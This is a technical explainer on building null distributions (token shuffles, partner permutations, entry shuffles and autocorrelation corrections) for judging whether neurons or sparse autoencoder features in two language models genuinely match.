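# Shuffle, document-swap and circular-shift nulls for comparing language model activations

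## Comparing two language models unit by unit, and what a null distribution is for

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As the model processes text, each of its internal components takes a numerical value, called its activation, at every token. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, often want to know whether two separately trained models have developed the same components. A common method is to run both models on the same text, record the activations, and look for pairs of components, one from each model, whose activations rise and fall together.

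The hard part is deciding how strong a correlation must be to count as a match. Some pairs of units correlate by chance, and with tens of thousands of units in each model, the largest chance correlation can be high. Researchers estimate how high with a null distribution, which is the set of values a similarity score takes after they remove the relation being tested. Common ways to remove it are to shuffle the order of one model's activations, pair the two models' activations on different documents, or shift one model's activation sequence relative to the other's. These procedures destroy different structure in the data, and one that destroys too much can make chance correlations look smaller than they are. This produces a lenient null, a distribution so narrow that too many matches pass as real.

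### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

The units being compared are components of two kinds. The first kind, neurons, are part of the model itself. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron layers process each token's internal vector separately. A neuron is one coordinate in the middle of a multilayer perceptron layer. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. GPT-2 medium, a small model by today's standards, has 98,304 neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compares models with up to about 2 million. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

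A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations to get around this problem. Its encoder turns the activation vector at a token into a long list of non-negative numbers, almost all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one fixed direction per entry, each scaled by that entry's number. Each entry in the list is called a feature, or in some papers a latent. The dictionary in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) has 32,768 features and allows 32 to be active on any input, so an average feature is active on about one in a thousand inputs.

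Two features can be compared by their activations or by their directions, and the two comparisons can give different results. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proved that two features can have exactly the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and be active in perfect proportion. Features from two different language models can be compared by their activations, since both models can be run on the same text, but their directions lie in different spaces and can't be readily compared.

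### From two matrices to a best match

Suppose the text has $T$ tokens, model A has $n_A$ units and model B has $n_B$. We record their activations in two matrices, $X$ of size $T \times n_A$ and $Y$ of size $T \times n_B$. The entry $X_{ti}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at token $t$. Each column contains one unit's activation sequence, and each row contains the activations of all the recorded units at one token. Row $t$ of $X$ and row $t$ of $Y$ correspond to the same piece of text.

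That last condition takes some work when the models tokenize text differently. Dravid and colleagues compare token boundaries by byte position, keep only the boundaries that both tokenizers share, and average each unit's activations over the tokens within each resulting span.

The usual score for a pair of units is the Pearson correlation,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(X_{ti}-\bar{X}_i)(Y_{tj}-\bar{Y}_j)}{s_i\, s_j},$$

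where $\bar{X}_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $i$ over all tokens, and likewise for unit $j$. The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the units' scales. For sparse units it depends on very few tokens. Take two units that are simply on or off, each on at 100 tokens out of a million. If they share 50 of those tokens, their correlation is almost exactly 0.5, and the other 999,850 tokens, where both are silent, contribute next to nothing. They still belong in the sum, as do the tokens where only one unit is on. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps positions where either model is at zero, on the grounds that a feature active in one model and silent in the other is a real disagreement.

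The best match of unit $i$ is the unit $j$ in model B with the highest $r_{ij}$, and its score is $M_i = \max_j r_{ij}$. Several units in A can have the same best match in B. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that 43 percent of the candidate dimensions were never a best match, while others were best matches repeatedly. Dravid and colleagues therefore accept a pair only if each unit is the other's best match, and other studies force a one-to-one assignment. *SharedSAE* points out that unrestricted best matches give an upper bound on what any one-to-one assignment could achieve.

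### The GPT-2 studies

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights, ran them on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation in each of the other four copies, averaged the four values, and subtracted the same average computed under a baseline. They called the difference the excess correlation and counted a neuron as universal if it was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small, so the paper gives a headline range of 1 to 5 percent.

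Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists, and the choice considerably affects the result. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens, which they call a relatively small amount. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of neurons counted as universal rose from 4.74 percent at 100,000 training steps to 5.71 percent at 300,000. At 300,000 steps, the share is 11.33 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 percent with 0.6, so moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves it.

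The baseline in both papers multiplies the second model's activations in each layer by a random matrix. Each rotated "unit" is then a random mixture of all the neurons in a layer, but token $t$ in one model is still paired with token $t$ in the other. The baseline therefore tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same layer, not how large the correlations would be if the match were accidental.

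Another result in the 2024 paper is only weak evidence that the matches are not due to chance. A neuron's best-match correlation hardly varied between partner models, with an average gap of 0.049 between its highest and lowest values. But the largest of some 98,000 chance correlations would also be about the same in every partner model. Distinguishing real matches from chance ones requires a null that breaks the alignment of the tokens.

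Counts of mutually matched neurons matter more now than in 2024, because Dravid and colleagues have fit a scaling law to them. In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the count grows as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7.

### Surrogates and the permutation p-value

A surrogate is one altered copy of the data. The researcher takes the two matrices, disturbs one of them so that its rows no longer line up with the other's, and computes the score again. Repeating this $B$ times gives $B$ values, and these make up the null distribution. If $b$ of them are at least as large as the score on the real data, the permutation p-value is

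$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

With 999 surrogates, 4 of which reach the real score, $p$ is 5/1000, or 0.005.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the p-value formula $(b+1)/(B+1)$ adds one to both counts. Under the null hypothesis, the real score is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ ranks among itself and the $B$ surrogate scores, so the probability that at most $b$ surrogates beat it is exactly $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Without the added ones, the p-value would be $b/B$, which is zero whenever the real score ranks first. That happens by chance once in $B+1$ tests on average. This hardly matters for one test, but with 98,304 neurons and 1,000 surrogates, about 98 neurons would get a p-value of zero even if none had a real match, and no correction for multiple testing can change a zero.

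Most problems with null distributions start with the assumption that the observed score is equally likely to take any rank. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, state what this assumption requires. Under the null hypothesis, altering the data must leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. The allowed alterations must also form a group, which means that the set includes leaving the data alone, each alteration can be undone by another in the set, and applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single one from the set. All possible reorderings of the tokens form a group, as do all circular shifts, which slide a sequence along and move whatever falls off the end to the start. Hand-picked subsets often don't form a group, and Hemerik and Goeman warn that the resulting test can be much too lenient or much too strict.

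Shuffling tokens requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the observations leaves their joint probability unchanged. If the two models' activations are independent, it is enough for the rows of one matrix to be exchangeable. Rows of activations from running text are not exchangeable, because a neuron that responds to medical prose is active for hundreds of tokens and then inactive for thousands. A shuffled copy of its sequence looks nothing like anything the model could have produced. Neighbouring brain volumes in fMRI also resemble each other, so *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* rules out exchanging volumes from different moments and shuffles the labels of the experimental tasks instead. Documents are a safer unit than tokens, at least if they were drawn at random from a large collection. Suvorikova and colleagues base their confidence intervals on independent documents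 for this reason.

Stationarity is a weaker property than exchangeability. A sequence is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. A unit that switches on for ten tokens at a time, at unpredictable places, is stationary but not exchangeable. Nulls that shift a sequence assume it is roughly stationary, but some units do not meet even that assumption. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose activation depends on the token's position in the context window.

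### Repeating the search inside every surrogate

A unit's best match is found by searching many candidates, so the null distribution has to account for that search. Suppose a given pair of unrelated units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of correlating above some value $c$. A unit in model A with 98,304 candidates in model B would then have about ten matches above $c$ by chance. If the candidates were independent, the chance of finding none would be below 1 in 10,000. If a researcher picked the best match on the real data and then shuffled only that pair's sequences, without repeating the search, nearly every unit would appear significant, because the surrogates would show how large one correlation gets by chance, while the real score is the largest of 98,304.

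The remedy is to treat the search as part of the score:

1. Alter the rows of $Y$ once, applying the same alteration to every column.
2. Recompute the correlation of unit $i$ with all $n_B$ altered columns.
3. Take the maximum again, whichever unit it now belongs to.
4. Repeat $B$ times and compare the real $M_i$ with these maxima.

More elaborate matching rules also have to be rerun on the null data. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), which compares sparse autoencoder features between multimodal language models, solves its one-to-one assignment again for each of 12,044 shifted copies of the data. Dravid and colleagues rerun their mutual matching after permuting one model's token positions, and the search alone still produces some 20 to 100 pairs.

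Step 1 alters whole rows because the units within a model are not independent. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the start of a sequence. Shuffling each column separately would make these near-copies independent, giving them 105 chances of a lucky match instead of roughly one. That makes the maximum under the null too large and the test too strict. If the score is a count of matches, the test can instead be too lenient, because near-copies tend to match or fail together, so their count varies more than a count over independent units.

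The search over the units of model A needs a correction too. To pass a standard Bonferroni correction at the 5 percent level, one of 98,304 neurons needs a p-value near 0.0000005, which the formula above cannot produce with fewer than about two million surrogates. *PERMUTOOLS* (2024), a software package for permutation tests, describes the usual solution, which is to record only the largest score over all variables in each surrogate and compare every real score with the distribution of those maxima. A thousand surrogates are then plenty, but the most erratic variables determine the threshold for all the others. *GLOW* (2026), a method for brain images, has to adjust its scores because the regions with the most freedom to fit the data would otherwise dominate the maximum. In language models, rarely active units are likely to dominate it.

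### What a null keeps and what it destroys

Seven properties of the data matter when judging any of these procedures. Most of the examples come from the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described.

| Property | What it refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values and sparsity | How large a unit's activations are, and at what share of tokens it is active | A feature active at one token in a thousand |
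| Autocorrelation | The correlation of a unit's sequence with itself a given number of tokens later | A neuron active throughout medical abstracts |
| Co-activation | Which units within one model are active together | The 105 start-of-sequence neurons |
| Position | Dependence on where in the context the token stands | A neuron whose activation follows token position whatever the text |
| Word identity | Dependence on the current token, or on a nearby one | A neuron for one word, or one active after a comma |
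| Topic | Dependence on what the passage is about | A neuron for places in Canada |
| Alignment | Row $t$ of both matrices belonging to the same token of the same text | Any two models reading one document together |

Every null has to destroy the alignment between the two units' activations, since that is the relation being tested. Anything else it destroys becomes another possible explanation for a small p-value. Suppose a shuffle destroys both alignment and autocorrelation, and the real score is higher than every surrogate score. The two units may share a function, or their activations may both vary slowly, since slowly varying sequences correlate by chance more than shuffled ones do.

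Word identity and topic are harder to classify because their effects depend on the alignment. Two neurons that respond to the same word correlate because both models process that word at the same token position. A null that exchanges activations only between occurrences of the same word preserves most of that correlation in the surrogates, so the pair no longer stands out. This null is much too strict for testing whether both neurons detect the word, but it is appropriate for testing whether they share something beyond the word. A plain shuffle would be too lenient for that second test.

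## Shuffling activations across token positions

The simplest way to break the alignment between two models' activations is to shuffle the rows of one model's activation matrix. This token shuffle happens after both models have processed the text, so each row is still an activation vector that the model produced for a token in its original context. Scrambling the text before a model processes it would change the activations themselves.

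The steps are:

1. Join the documents end to end, so that the token positions in $X$ and $Y$ run from 1 to $n$.
2. Draw a random reordering $\pi$ of these positions, with every reordering equally likely.
3. Build a shuffled copy of $Y$ whose row $t$ is the old row $\pi(t)$. Leave $X$ alone.
4. Score this surrogate, repeating any search for best matches, and return to step 2 for the next one.

Dravid and colleagues shuffle one model's positions across the whole set of about 10 million tokens, three times at each model scale. Three shuffles are enough to estimate roughly how many mutual matches arise by chance, but they can't give a p-value below 1/4.

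### The spread of a shuffled correlation

The spread of chance correlations under a token shuffle has an exact formula. Take any two sequences of length $n$ and standardize them, so that each has mean 0 and mean square 1. Call the results $a_t$ and $b_t$. After a shuffle, their correlation is

$$r_\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\, b_{\pi(t)}.$$

Both sequences are fixed here, and only $\pi$ is random. Every value of $b$ is equally likely to land at position $t$, and these values average 0, so $r_\pi$ has mean 0. Its variance is therefore the average of its square:

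$$\mathbb{E}[r_\pi^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_t a_t^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[b_{\pi(t)}^2\big] + \sum_{s\neq t} a_s a_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[b_{\pi(s)}b_{\pi(t)}\big]\right).$$

The sum on the left equals $n$, since both sequences have mean square 1. In the sum on the right, the expectation is slightly negative. Once one value of $b$ has landed at position $s$, the other $n-1$ values add up to its negative, so the average product is $-1/(n-1)$. The products $a_s a_t$ over all pairs of different positions add up to $-n$, because the whole of $a$ sums to zero. Putting these together gives

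$$\mathrm{Var}(r_\pi) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(n + \frac{n}{n-1}\right) = \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The formula holds for dense units, sparse units and units with a few enormous values, as long as neither sequence is constant.

This null is very narrow at the sample sizes in use. Its standard deviation is about 0.0003 for the 10 million tokens of Dravid and colleagues, and 0.0001 for the 100 million tokens of the original GPT-2 study. If the null is roughly normal, the largest of 98,304 independent chance correlations is typically 4.3 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.0004 in the GPT-2 case. That study's threshold of 0.5 is more than a thousand times higher. Beating a token shuffle therefore gives almost no information about how strong a match is. The null also keeps narrowing as the text gets longer, while the real correlation settles at some value, so a real correlation of 0.01 will eventually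 pass, whatever its cause.

The derivation does not use the order of the values, so a unit that stays on for whole documents gets the same spread as one that switches on and off from token to token. This makes the shuffle's null distribution too narrow for running text.

### One permutation for all units, or one for each

Step 3 applies a single reordering to every column of $Y$. A researcher could instead draw a separate reordering for each unit. For any one pair of units, the two versions give the same null distribution, with the variance just derived, but they differ in how the scores of different candidates depend on one another.

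Let units $j$ and $k$ belong to model B, and let $r_{jk}$ be the correlation between them on the text. Repeating the derivation with two different $b$ sequences gives the covariance of their shuffled correlations with unit $i$ of model A:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(r_\pi(i,j),\, r_\pi(i,k)\big) = \frac{r_{jk}}{n-1}.$$

Dividing by the variance gives the correlation between the two chance scores across surrogates, which is exactly $r_{jk}$. Two near-copies in model B therefore get nearly the same chance score in every surrogate. Permuting them separately reduces that correlation to zero, as if model B had no near-copies.

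This is why separate permutations make the null for a best match too large. Suppose the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium fell into 1,000 groups of near-identical neurons. With one permutation for all units, the largest chance score would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above zero. With separate permutations it would be 4.3, about a third higher. A real best match at 4 standard deviations would usually exceed the largest chance score from a single shared permutation, but not the one from separate permutations.

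The effect on a count of mutual best matches can be far larger. If all scores were independent, a given pair would be a mutual match whenever its score was the largest of the $n_A + n_B - 1$ scores in its row and column. The expected number of chance matches would then be

$$\frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B - 1},$$

or about 20,000 pairs for two models with 40,000 neurons each. The smallest language models that Dravid and colleagues compare are about that size, yet their joint shuffle leaves only 20 to 100 pairs at any scale. The likely reason is co-activation. Many correlated units share one best match in the other model, and that unit can return the choice to only one of them. Shuffling every unit of both models separately would remove this crowding and inflate the null count to tens of thousands.

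Moving all of one model's features together is the right default for both kinds of score. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* also does this, but it shifts the features instead of shuffling them because their activations are autocorrelated.

When a test uses the maximum score over all units, the unit with the highest score can differ between surrogates without making the test invalid, because the real maximum is compared with other maxima. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this point about a score that takes the largest difference in mean activation over all features. The real maximum was 31.55, while the maxima from 200 permutations averaged 1.43 and none reached the real value.

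### Rare units have a skewed null

The variance is the same for all units, but the shape of the distribution is not. Consider two on-off units, each active at $m$ of the $n$ tokens. A shuffle leaves both counts alone and changes only $k$, the number of tokens at which the two units are active together. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{k - m^2/n}{m - m^2/n},$$

and $k$ follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that describes how many winning tickets turn up in a handful drawn from a box.

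In the extreme case, each unit is active at a single token out of a million. On average, one shuffle in a million aligns the two active tokens and gives a correlation of 1. All the others give −0.000001. The standard deviation is still 0.001, matching the formula, but nearly all of it comes from that one outcome.

Two units that are each active at 100 tokens in a million behave similarly. In about 99 percent of shuffles, they are never active at the same token, and their correlation is −0.0001. In almost all the rest, they share one token, and their correlation is 0.01, which is ten standard deviations above zero. The null therefore has a long right tail. Its skewness is approximately the product of the two units' own skewnesses divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For this pair, the null's skewness is about 10, compared with 0 for a normal distribution.

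The tail matters most in a search for the best match. The table gives the largest correlation that typically arises by chance over a million tokens when a unit is compared with 32,768 candidates, each as rare as the unit and active at unrelated positions.

| Tokens at which each unit is active | Average number of shared tokens per pair | Typical best match by chance | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
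| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 4 |

A normal approximation with variance $1/(n-1)$ would put the best match at 0.004 in every row. That value is too low by a factor of about 25 for the rarest units, so a z-score based on that variance would make a single coincidence look highly significant. The permutation p-value avoids this error by comparing the real score with surrogates that have the same sparsity. The comparison must still be made separately for each unit, or at least for units of similar sparsity, because pooling the surrogate scores of all units would make the threshold too lenient for rare units and too strict for common ones.

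Even this skewed null understates how often large overlaps occur by chance, because it scatters the active tokens individually. Real features often stay active for several tokens in a row, and when two such runs overlap, they tend to share several tokens.

### What a small p-value rules out

Of the seven properties in the checklist, the token shuffle preserves values and sparsity exactly, and it preserves co-activation if all units share one permutation. It destroys autocorrelation and alignment. It also destroys any agreement that comes from position, word identity or topic, because the activation at an early token, a comma or a word in a sentence about Canada is now paired with the activation at an arbitrary token in the other model.

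The shuffle therefore tests the joint hypothesis that the tokens are exchangeable and the two units are unrelated. A small p-value is evidence against the combination, and either part may be false.

Token position gives a simple example in which only exchangeability fails. Suppose the context window has 1,000 tokens and two units are silent after the first 100. Within those 100, each unit is active at a random half of the tokens, independently of the other, yet their correlation over the whole text is 0.47. In a million tokens the shuffle null has a standard deviation of 0.001, so the p-value will be as small as the number of surrogates allows. The units are both active only at early tokens, which might count as a match for some purposes, but the p-value does not distinguish this from two units detecting the same rare word.

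Sampling sequences independently, as Dravid and colleagues did from the Pile, doesn't fix this problem, because it makes whole sequences exchangeable but not the tokens inside them. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging each document's squared activations and products of activations over its tokens, then computing confidence intervals that assume the documents are independent.

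Even an untrained encoder can beat a shuffle null. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different encoders arrange the same words. For its null, the paper shuffles word labels among words of equal length in one encoder and keeps the other encoder's similarity matrix fixed. The shuffled words correspond to tokens here. Every real score, including those for an untrained encoder, was higher than all of its permuted scores. Beating this null therefore can't be evidence that an encoder has learned what words mean. A network with random weights probably still gives similar outputs for words that look alike.

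Running the same matching on untrained networks tests for this directly, because the tokens stay aligned but the networks have learned nothing. Dravid and colleagues did this with three random seeds and found few matches in either language or vision models. The number of matches did not grow systematically with model size. These results are better evidence that their scaling trend comes from training than the token shuffle is, but they don't provide a chance level for an individual pair of trained neurons.

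### Permuting which unit goes with which

Papers on feature matching also use "permutation" for a control that keeps both activation matrices in their original token order and randomly reassigns the partners in the finished list of matches. This control tests whether matched units are more alike than random pairs of units on the same text. It does not estimate how large a correlation would be if the two models' activations were unrelated.

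Permuting the matched partners is an informative control only if the final score measures something other than the quantity used to select the matches. Otherwise the control is circular, and the matched pairs score much higher than the permuted ones even when both matrices contain pure noise. This happens because each unit's best match is the highest of thousands of correlations, while a randomly assigned partner has a correlation near zero.

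*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) meets this condition in a study of vision models. Li trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer from different random seeds and matched their features one to one by decoder direction. To score a pair, Li ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution and running the remaining layers, then compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original feature.

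In three settings, each with a different combination of model, layer and dictionary size, 12 to 70 percent of matched pairs passed. Li then sampled 128 features per setting and gave each one the match of another sampled feature, using three different permutations. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed. Of the 512 correctly matched pairs for the same features in each setting, 54, 230 and 356 passed.

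The zero is unsurprising, because a pair passes only if its two changes in output have a cosine of at least 0.87, and two arbitrary features out of several thousand will hardly ever come that close. The result shows that the matching does much better than random assignment, but not that it finds the best partner or that training created the agreement. Li added the control after seeing the main results and says that it "isolates no effect of decoder learning", since both features in every permuted pair come from trained autoencoders. A separate control with random decoder directions tests for that effect, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

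To check the method, Li also made a copy of each autoencoder and moved its encoder rows, which determine when a feature is active, to different features. He left the decoder directions in place, so every pair had identical decoder directions. None of the 640 pairs passed.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used random pairing as their main null in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched features from two models by activation correlation on the same tokens, then tested whether the matched features' decoder directions had a similar geometry in both models. One of their measures was singular value canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of coordinates in two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. In one comparison, it gave 0.73 for matched features and 0.004 for randomly paired ones.

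Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features that share a theme, such as emotions. One test shuffles the pairings within the group, and another draws random sets of features of the same size. Both change which features are paired and leave the tokens unchanged. The comparison is not circular, because the researchers matched features by their activations and scored them by their directions. But it measures the geometry of the whole set and gives no p-value for any single match.

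Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, permuted feature identities inside a single language model. They used one random permutation $\pi$ of the feature indices for every input, so the activation of feature $j$ scaled the decoder direction of feature $\pi(j)$. The number of active features and their values stayed the same at every token, but the model's prediction loss moved much further from its original value in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. This shows that sparsity alone does not explain how well the autoencoder preserves predictions, but it does not show whether features in two models match.

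Other work uses permutations to match features rather than to build a null. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) searched for the reordering of one layer's features that brings their weights closest to those of another layer's features. They used no text for this step, so there were no tokens to shuffle.

### Permuting the entries of a similarity matrix

Some studies compare whole similarity matrices instead of single pairs. Each matrix records how similar every unit is to every other unit in some representation, and the score is the correlation between the entries of two matrices. A researcher can build the null by permuting the units, which moves whole rows and columns together, or by shuffling individual entries.

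In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity between neurons' activity in two visual areas of the monkey brain, V1 and V4, with the similarity between image and language representations of the pictures that activated each neuron most. For the null, they permuted the row and column labels of one similarity matrix together 10,000 times. They avoided shuffling individual entries because it "produces an implausibly easy null".

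The $1/(n-1)$ result applies to shuffling entries, which is a full shuffle of two fixed sequences, with $n$ now the number of entries above the diagonal. The 438 neurons in V1 give 95,703 such entries, so 95 percent of entry shuffles would give a correlation below about 0.005. The corresponding thresholds under the joint permutation reached 0.032, roughly six times as high, so the entry shuffle is an easier test to pass. In V4, with 205 neurons, the thresholds are 0.011 for the entry shuffle and up to 0.020 for the joint permutation. The entry shuffle ignores the dependence between entries that share a neuron (each V1 neuron contributes to 437 entries), just as permuting each unit separately ignores co-activation. The main finding holds under either shuffle, since even the weak correlation of 0.23 between V1 activity and short verbal descriptions of the neurons is far above both thresholds.

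The two procedures can also give similar results. *Perturbation* (2026) compares 33-by-33 matrices from seven untrained copies of RoBERTa-large, a language model, to see whether the same columns stand out in each. Permuting whole columns gave a p-value of 0.720, and shuffling all the entries gave 0.725. If the entry shuffle had halved the width of a roughly normal null distribution, its p-value would have been near 0.88. The agreement suggests that these matrices had little column structure to preserve, as expected without training. It doesn't justify shuffling entries in trained models, where units are strongly related to one another.

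## Autocorrelation in text and the spread of chance correlations

Under a token shuffle, chance correlations have variance $1/(n-1)$, which is too small for pairs of units that vary slowly. A unit that responds to legal prose may stay high for a whole contract and low for the recipe that follows, so its 2,000 values over the two documents amount to far fewer than 2,000 independent observations.

Yule (1926) illustrated this problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* with segments cut from two sine waves of the same period, one a quarter of a period behind the other. Over a full period, the waves have zero correlation. Over a much shorter segment, both are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is usually close to 1 or −1, depending on where the segment falls. Measuring the segment at more points adds observations but hardly changes the correlation.

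Random walks are a more extreme case. Each value is the previous value plus an independent random step, so the walk never settles around a fixed level. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, credits Yule with showing by simulation that the correlation between independent random walks does not seem to converge as they get longer. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) describes the limiting distribution, which covers the whole range from −1 to 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.49, so a correlation as large as 0.5 can easily arise by chance, and is about as likely with ten million steps as with ten thousand.

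Distance correlation, a more general similarity score that also detects nonlinear relations, has the same weakness. Its true value is zero for independent variables, including the values of two independent random walks at any fixed time. Yet *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes simulations of 1,000 pairs of independent walks, each 500 steps long, that produced substantial distance correlations.

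Most units in a language model probably behave less badly than this, because they keep returning to a baseline. A better model is a first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), process, a stationary sequence in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation between two independent sequences of this kind is approximately normal around zero in long samples. The spread of this correlation shrinks as the text gets longer, but can be several times the spread under a token shuffle.

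### The variance for two independent stationary sequences

Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be two independent stationary sequences, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Write $\rho_A(k)$ and $\rho_B(k)$ for their autocorrelations at a lag of $k$ tokens. Their correlation over $n$ tokens is approximately the average of the products $x_t y_t$, which has mean 0, so its variance is the expected value of its square. Independence allows the expectation to be split into two factors:

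$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}\mathbb{E}[x_s x_t]\,\mathbb{E}[y_s y_t] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-(n-1)}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{|k|}{n}\right)\rho_A(k)\,\rho_B(k).$$

The factor in brackets appears because only $n-|k|$ pairs of positions are $k$ tokens apart. If the autocorrelations die out well before $n$ tokens, this factor is close to 1 wherever it matters, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_A(k)\,\rho_B(k).$$

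*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces versions of this result to the 1930s and 1940s. The term at lag zero is always 1, and it alone gives a variance of $1/n$, almost exactly the shuffle's value. Shuffling removes all the other terms because it scatters neighbouring values.

If the autocorrelations decay geometrically, as in an AR(1) process, then $\rho_A(k)=a^{|k|}$ and $\rho_B(k)=b^{|k|}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the autocorrelations at a lag of one token. The sum is then a geometric series:

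$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(ab)^k\right) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same spread. In general it is $n$ divided by the sum of the products of the autocorrelations, and for geometric decay it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

Bartlett derived this version in 1935, and it is still used in other fields. For example, *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses it to test correlations for significance.

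Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens and two unrelated units both have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. Then $ab = 0.81$, and the variance of their sample correlation is $1.81/0.19$, or about 9.5, times the variance under the shuffle. The standard deviation is 0.0098, compared with 0.0032 under the shuffle, and the effective sample size is about 10,500. Under the shuffle, a correlation of 0.0126 is 4 standard deviations above zero, and one at least that large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. With the correct standard deviation, it is 1.3 standard deviations above zero, and one at least that large occurs by chance about once in ten tests.

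| Lag-one autocorrelations | Variance relative to the shuffle | Standard deviation relative to the shuffle | Effective sample size for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 60,000 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 38,000 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 10,500 |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 17 | 4.2 | 5,800 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

The first row has no inflation because every product in the sum is zero except the one at lag zero. A slow unit therefore doesn't inflate the variance when its partner varies independently from token to token. Inflation occurs when both units are slow, so the effective sample size depends on the pair, not on the text or either unit alone. The shuffle can also overestimate the variance. If one unit has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5 and the other has −0.5, the true variance is only 0.6 times the shuffle's, and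 the shuffle is too strict. Small negative autocorrelations do occur in text, since a comma rarely follows another comma.

Searching for the best match makes the error much worse. Suppose a unit and 98,304 unrelated candidates in the other model all have lag-one autocorrelations of 0.9. If the candidates are independent of one another, the largest correlation under a token shuffle is typically 4.3 of the shuffle's standard deviations above zero. That is only 1.4 true standard deviations, so about 8,000 candidates would exceed it on the real data. The real best match would exceed the best match in practically every surrogate, and the unit would get the smallest p-value that the number of surrogates allows, even though it has no counterpart in the other model.

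### Correlations that last for a whole document

Correlations in language persist over longer distances than they would under geometric decay. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, summarize two results about text. Alvarez-Lacalle and colleagues traced its long-range correlations to the hierarchy of paragraphs and chapters. Lin and Tegmark showed that hierarchical grammars typically produce correlations that decay as a power of the distance, whereas a process whose next step depends only on its current state produces exponential decay, the continuous form of geometric decay.

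Power-law decay can slow the rate at which the spread shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose the two autocorrelations fall off as $k^{-\alpha}$ and $k^{-\beta}$, so their product falls off as $k^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha+\beta$ is greater than 1, the sum over lags converges and the variance still shrinks as $1/n$. If $\alpha+\beta$ is less than 1, the sum keeps growing with the length of the text, and the variance shrinks only as $n^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.25$, a text 100 times as long reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. A fixed inflation factor cannot correct the shuffle in this case, because the factor by which the shuffle underestimates the spread grows with the length of the text.

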